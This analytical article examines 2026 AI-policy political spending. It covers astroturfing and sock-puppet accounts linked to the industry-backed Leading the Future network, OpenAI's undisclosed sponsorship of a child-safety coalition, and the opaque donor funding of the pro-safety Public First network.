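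### The anonymous accounts

Lorenz and Johnston then worked together to connect Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. "John Doomer" responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The account also called supporters of AI "assimilated" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling in their data centres.

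The rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People associated with the super PAC blamed such attacks on inflammatory language about AI, and John Doomer was using that kind of language.

In early June, Build American AI admitted that an "outside vendor" was behind several of the anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed, as Transformer reported. The accounts were sock puppets, run under false identities to hide who was speaking. This is the clearest case of astroturfing among the four, because the organisation itself confirmed that its contractor had invented the speakers. Unusually, the John Doomer account faked opposition to the industry instead of support for it, which might lead a legislator who saw it to conclude that safety advocates were dangerous.

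The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* overstates the content of the posts described here, which are menacing but never call for an attack on a person or a building. The group also says the accounts' posts were spread almost entirely by people close to the network, including Vlasto and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. Sharing a post doesn't prove either man knew who had written it.

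Johnston also documented automated accounts with sexual profiles promoting posts by groups the network funds. This is weaker evidence, because anyone can direct bots at someone else's posts.

Contractors sometimes use methods their clients never asked about, so the network's explanation for Acutus was believable on its own. It became less believable when Build American AI offered much the same explanation for the fake accounts a few weeks later. SM4's claim to have reported directly to Vlasto also suggests the network's leaders supervised some of this work closely. But SM4 ran the influencer campaign, and its account doesn't cover who approved John Doomer, which an instruction or an invoice would establish.

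### The super PACs' payments and messages

It is hard to identify the network's contractors from its super PACs' filings. In a complaint to the FEC in May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center showed that American Mission had paid 94.4% of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid 96.8% to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, give mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and have no website. In the filings, the payments to Summit Ridge cover everything from television advertising and text messages to consulting and banking fees.

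By late October 2026, American Mission had reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, and Think Big $21.3 million through Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny. The combined $38.7 million was most of what the network spent during the year.

Super PACs must report whom they pay. The Campaign Legal Center argues that these companies are extensions of the super PACs rather than genuine vendors, so the super PACs should name the firms that did the work. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the group, suggested that some of those firms may not want the public to know they are involved. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint because it lacks a quorum. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, though it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal.

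If the complaint is right, the super PACs broke an important disclosure rule by hiding their contractors, but they did not hide their donors. Voters could still look up the millions that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave. The arrangement matters here mostly because it makes the network's excuses harder to check. If the vendor behind the fake accounts had also worked for Think Big, for example, the super PAC's filings might show only a payment to Lantern.

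Voters could learn little from the advertisements about what the sponsors wanted. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while its sister committee, American Mission, was running the "MAGA warrior" advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas. The two committees' mission statements, about keeping America ahead in AI, are almost identical apart from the party each supports. A voter in either state could learn the committee's name from its advertisement without learning what the two committees had in common.

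### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Leading the Future's filings list OpenAI's president and his wife, but not the company. Critics often call the group "OpenAI's super PAC". If that were accurate, the filings would be misleading about its most important sponsor.

OpenAI rejected the description on 1 June 2026, after employees pressed its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. Lovely reports that Kwon previewed the company's statement for staff that day. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had not given money to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". It also said that groups campaigning on AI should be "honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing.

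OpenAI's statement left out Lehane's part in creating the network. He had helped build the crypto industry's political operation before joining OpenAI, and was one of several people who advised on setting up Leading the Future, its super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles believe he also picked Vlasto to help run it. When Transformer asked about this, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it. Lehane says he was consulted at the beginning and is not involved now. His account is compatible with everything in OpenAI's statement but gives a rather different impression of the relationship.

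Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had given a more damaging account a month earlier. He told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, not him.

Leading the Future responded that neither it nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Its claim about donations can be true only of direct ones, because the Brockmans supplied about a third of the money in Leading the Future's main committee, which had transferred $500,000 to Build American AI by the end of 2025.

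The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that Leamer thought of the Brockmans' gift as OpenAI's. If so, he was wrong about the legal donor, but his mistake matters because he ran one of the organisations the gift funded. Congressional staff apparently make the same assumption. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington quoted by Obsolete, said that congressional offices routinely tell people what "OpenAI wants" and then describe Leading the Future's position. An executive's personal donation can thus give a company influence while letting it disown the results.

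The network also seems to have followed OpenAI's lead on policy. In the spring, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed both bills. This suggests that OpenAI influenced the network's positions even when the network's largest donors disagreed. Still, Build American AI waited until SB 315 had passed, so it may have endorsed the bill to look reasonable after losing the fight over it.

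By October the network's candidates still did not fit well with OpenAI's public position. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reported that the network was backing Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who wanted to block states from regulating AI, while OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules. Brockman's spokesperson would not discuss his donations.

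Lehane's founding role and the Brockmans' money are well established. Leamer's texts are the only direct evidence that the company itself paid or had a say, and both organisations deny that it did either.

### The child-safety coalition

OpenAI's own conduct is easier to judge in a case unrelated to Leading the Future. In January 2026, the company and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, agreed to replace their competing California ballot measures with a joint proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required AI companies to verify users' ages and add protections for children. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the agreement, so OpenAI's support for the measure was public.

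The organisers concealed their sponsor when they asked other groups for support. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that children's groups had endorsed the policy priorities of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition without knowing that OpenAI was its only funder. Three of OpenAI's lawyers had formed the coalition, according to Mysterium VPN, a software company whose blog summarises the Standard's findings. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and the coalition's website did not mention OpenAI. At least two groups withdrew. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that discovering OpenAI's role left "a very grimy feeling", but did not accuse the organisers of outright lying.

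According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment by the time of publication. Official records offer the company a partial defence, because anyone who looked up the committee could have found its sponsor. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state in January, names the committee as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child safety. The local television station NBC Bay Area also covered the connection, but a summary of its report in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* describes OpenAI as "joining forces" with a coalition that OpenAI's own lawyers had set up.

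Futurism calls the coalition a front group, which is a fair description of how it recruited, even though the state filing was accurate. Like the supporters of Friends of Glass, the endorsing organisations were real and sincere, and their endorsements were valuable because they seemed independent of the industry. They needed to know about OpenAI before they signed, and the filing was a poor substitute for telling them in the email. Two months after the Standard's report, OpenAI told other groups to be honest about whom they represent.

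## Do the pro-safety groups hide their funders or pay for support too?

Public First, the main network opposing Leading the Future, discloses less about its donors than Leading the Future does. Most of the money in its super PACs came from donors whose names aren't public. There is much less evidence that safety groups have faked public support, although they too pay people to make videos.

### Public First and its donors

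Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network in late 2025. Its central group, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and gives money to three super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists Carson as the leader of Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart as the leader of Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. The third super PAC, Public First, is bipartisan and mostly passes its money to the other two.

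Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the group would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention any limit on election spending. Many news organisations assumed the money would help elect candidates. Transformer corrected this in the spring in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, after asking Anthropic whether its gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic replied that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. It gave another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic says neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election at any level of government.

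Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* used first-quarter filings to trace some of the super PACs' funding. Public First Action had passed them at least $5.5 million, separate from the direct donations by six individuals listed in the filings. If the group was honouring the restriction on Anthropic's money, at least $5.5 million had come from other donors, whom the nonprofit did not have to name. The dated transfers in Citation Needed's tracker add up to $5.55 million by the end of March, which supports the calculation.

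The sum has since more than quadrupled. The table uses filings up to 30 September 2026, taken from Transformer's tracker and its page on the Republican committee, *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Super PAC | From Public First Action | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million | $20.7 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million | $8.4 million |
| Public First | $1 million | $4.9 million |

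The nonprofit supplied $24.3 million of the roughly $29.7 million the three super PACs raised, excluding transfers between them, which the last column counts twice. About 82% of their money therefore has no traceable source, whereas four named people supplied 99% of the donations listed for Leading the Future's super PACs.

An early Gizmodo report, summarising the New York Times, linked the network to the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A representative of Moskovitz said that neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were funding the network.

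Most of the money from named donors came from Anthropic's staff, who gave the Public First super PAC about $3.2 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that the super PAC may spend his personal gift on campaigns, unlike the company's. Amodei's $1 million should count as Anthropic's money if the Brockmans' $25 million counts as OpenAI's.

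Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, said that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". He is right. Kamala Harris's supporters, for example, moved $260 million through a nonprofit in 2024. But voters are no better informed just because the practice is common, and when Transformer wrote, no other AI nonprofit was sending money to super PACs.

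Public First Action also lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer concedes that AI transparency and donor transparency have different purposes, since the first helps the public judge dangerous products and the second helps prevent corruption. A person could consistently want the first without caring much about the second. But keeping its donors secret makes it harder for Public First to accuse its opponents of hiding their aims.

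Anthropic's motive is also in question. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts the company among the industry donors who have together given more than $180 million to shape their own regulation. Anthropic welcomes scrutiny of itself and says that transparency rules should exempt smaller developers. This exemption answers the complaint that it wants to crush start-ups, but the rules could still help Anthropic if they cost its largest rivals more to follow.

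### Does a restricted gift free other money for elections?

Anthropic's $40 million can free other donors' money for the super PACs by covering Public First Action's spending on polling, staff and public education. This happens only if the group would have paid for that work without Anthropic's gift.

Tax law provides a less obvious route, because a donation that can't be spent on elections can still raise the amount a nonprofit may spend on them. A 501(c)(4) may not make electoral politics its primary activity, which most people take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on politics. A nonprofit with $30 million in unrestricted funds could therefore spend just under $15 million on elections. If a company then gave it $20 million for education only, its budget would rise to $50 million and its limit to just under $25 million.

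Public First Action may have been able to stay under the limit without Anthropic's money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports the group's own total at the end of June, which nobody outside the group can check. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from others. The nonprofit's known transfers to political committees, including $2 million to an outside group, come to $26.3 million, or 44% of that $60 million. That share would be under the limit, provided the group spent the rest on other work.

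The line between education and electioneering is also unclear. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement praised Gottheimer but didn't tell viewers how to vote, so it may not count as political activity.

Anthropic's name probably helped Public First too. Transformer argues that the company's apparent backing made the group look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, and neither Anthropic nor Public First corrected the reports. For at least two months, any legislator who expected Anthropic's millions to protect him in an election was mistaken.

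### The Colorado primary

The most serious case against Public First comes from a Democratic House primary in Colorado. Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The fund then spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel and $1 million attacking his opponent, Shannon Bird. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the transfer the day after Rutinel won. Neither group had announced it, and the deadline for disclosing it in filings fell after the vote.

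The advertisements Transformer found on Google and Meta were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights, not AI, so voters couldn't see who had supplied the money or what that donor wanted. Manhattan voters were in a similar position when Leading the Future attacked Bores over immigration enforcement, although those donors' names were in the filings.

Public First's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the contributions and said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself. The fund is a real organisation and had endorsed Rutinel eight months earlier, so its support for him was genuine. It may also have been better than Public First at reaching voters in a district that is 40% Latino. But the New York Times had reported that the Democrats' main House super PAC was discouraging AI groups from spending in the race, which gave Public First a reason to keep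 quiet about its contributions. The arrangement was legal, but Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, whom Transformer briefed without naming the groups, said it fitted "a variety of tactics" for concealing the source of money.

Even Public First's open spending can be hard to recognise as AI-related. The Texas Tribune noted that names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC give voters no hint of a connection with AI.

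### The Guardrails Alliance and DREAM NYC

Two smaller pro-safety super PACs do name their donors. One is the Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded and which campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights. Seven current OpenAI employees have given it more than $215,000, including $200,000 from the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

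The employees' gifts are good evidence of disagreement inside OpenAI, but not of a mass movement among technology workers. They also make the Guardrails Alliance look bigger than it was. It had received only about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with the $5 million attributed to it before the New York primary, so it can't account for most of the pro-Bores money from outside Public First.

DREAM NYC accounts for more of it, having spent about $2.48 million on Bores. According to Transformer's tracker, it had raised $402,510 by the end of March, including $290,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee. Cerón Uribe also gave it $200,000. Transformer reports that a government accountability group thought DREAM NYC's ties to the Bores campaign were close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination. Coordination would be a serious breach of super PAC rules, but it would not be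 astroturfing, and the concern about close ties is far from proof that the group and the campaign planned their spending together.

### Why the two sides' totals don't compare

Both camps describe themselves as outspent, and each can choose totals that support the claim. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* combines $5.9 billion that donors linked to effective altruism or Anthropic have already given with $37.8 billion that they have promised. Much of the promised money depends on Anthropic's founders selling shares and keeping pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, roughly three times Weiss-Blatt's total for all donors to the field of AI risk, so most of those grants presumably had nothing to do with AI.

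Even an accurate total for AI safety philanthropy would measure something different from a super PAC's budget. The philanthropy total covers many years of research, salaries and university grants, while Leading the Future raised its money for one election cycle and could spend nearly all of it on advertisements. Comparing the two also leaves out what AI companies spend on lobbying, publicity and policy research, which is the closest equivalent to much of the philanthropy.

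By late June, the pro-safety super PACs had spent more on elections than the industry's side, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of the campaign, Public First's two advertising committees had spent about $26.4 million and Leading the Future's network $37.6 million.

### Paid creators

Safety groups also pay for videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Everything on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme that plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on the condition that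 60% of their output was about AI's effects on society.

These groups have been much more open than Build American AI was. ControlAI and the institute discussed their payments with a reporter, and the institute advertises its programme on its website. The public learned of the industry's campaign because Taylor Lorenz received an offer and wrote about it. The safety groups also seem to have allowed more disagreement. Green took ControlAI's money and still said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

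Viewers may not know what a reporter was told, though. A sponsored episode that names its sponsor passes the disclosure test, but a fellow's video about jobs, posted among her usual videos, might give viewers no reason to suspect that a fellowship had influenced the subject. The Inquirer doesn't report how consistently the creators labelled their work, so the comparison favours the safety groups more clearly on openness about the programmes than on openness in the videos.

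### Humans First

The accusation closest to classic astroturfing concerns Humans First, which calls itself a "nonpartisan social movement" of everyday people. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article from a conservative newsletter, reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal founded the group while working at the Center for AI Safety. That nonprofit has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier says that the founders do not appear on the group's website, and that its early Instagram account showed almost only staff of organisations linked to effective altruism.

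If this is accurate, Humans First has a problem with the first test and had one with the second, at least at the beginning. People deciding whether to join a movement of ordinary citizens would want to know that professional AI safety advocates started it. But the $12 million went to the founders' employer, and The Dossier doesn't trace any of it to Humans First. It also doesn't show who attends the group's town halls now.

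The article gives almost no support for its larger claim, that the group is a "censorship vehicle". It infers a plan to control speech from the word "safety". It also weakens its own case by accepting that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who signed a related declaration on AI, may have reached their views independently.

The Dossier prints no reply from Humans First. The group's best available defence is probably the involvement of Joe Allen, a correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* who co-founded the group and is now a senior fellow. His role makes it harder to call the group a disguise for Bay Area progressives, but it doesn't show that the group has grassroots members. A list of funders and local membership figures would be stronger evidence.

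### Who funds the investigators?

Much of the evidence against the industry's network comes from Transformer and the Midas Project, neither of which is neutral about AI. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI told Transformer that its funders and its staff's former employers included Open Philanthropy, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center, and accused them all of an "ideological crusade". Transformer printed his statement in *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* and directed readers to a full list of its own donors and those of its publisher, Tarbell. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project has denied receiving money from Musk, but that doesn't identify his donors.

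This funding could affect which stories the investigators pursue. It matters less for the main findings against the industry, because Build American AI admitted that a vendor ran the fake accounts, Leading the Future admitted that a contractor used Acutus, and the FEC filings are public. Transformer also broke the stories about Anthropic's restriction, the anonymous $5.5 million and the Colorado transfer, which all embarrassed the side its critics say it serves.

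### Is public concern manufactured?

Concern about AI is widespread. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But the poll doesn't show where that concern came from. Safety groups have made the same complaint for years, so Sacks could cite the result as evidence that their campaign worked.

He would have more trouble making that case about opposition to data centres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Moskovitz and Tallinn paid researchers to study different dangers. The votes don't show support for Public First's programme either, since people can oppose a data centre because of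 its noise without having any opinion on safety tests for AI models.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The finding is more believable because the foundation had reason to hope for a different answer. It also fits the history of the spending. For about a decade, according to the Inquirer, the donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, and their groups turned to social video only recently. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, still complains of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

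According to the Inquirer, populist anger at AI companies allowed the safety groups to find new allies, including labour unions and a conservative think tank, many of whom do not share the groups' worst fears about AI.
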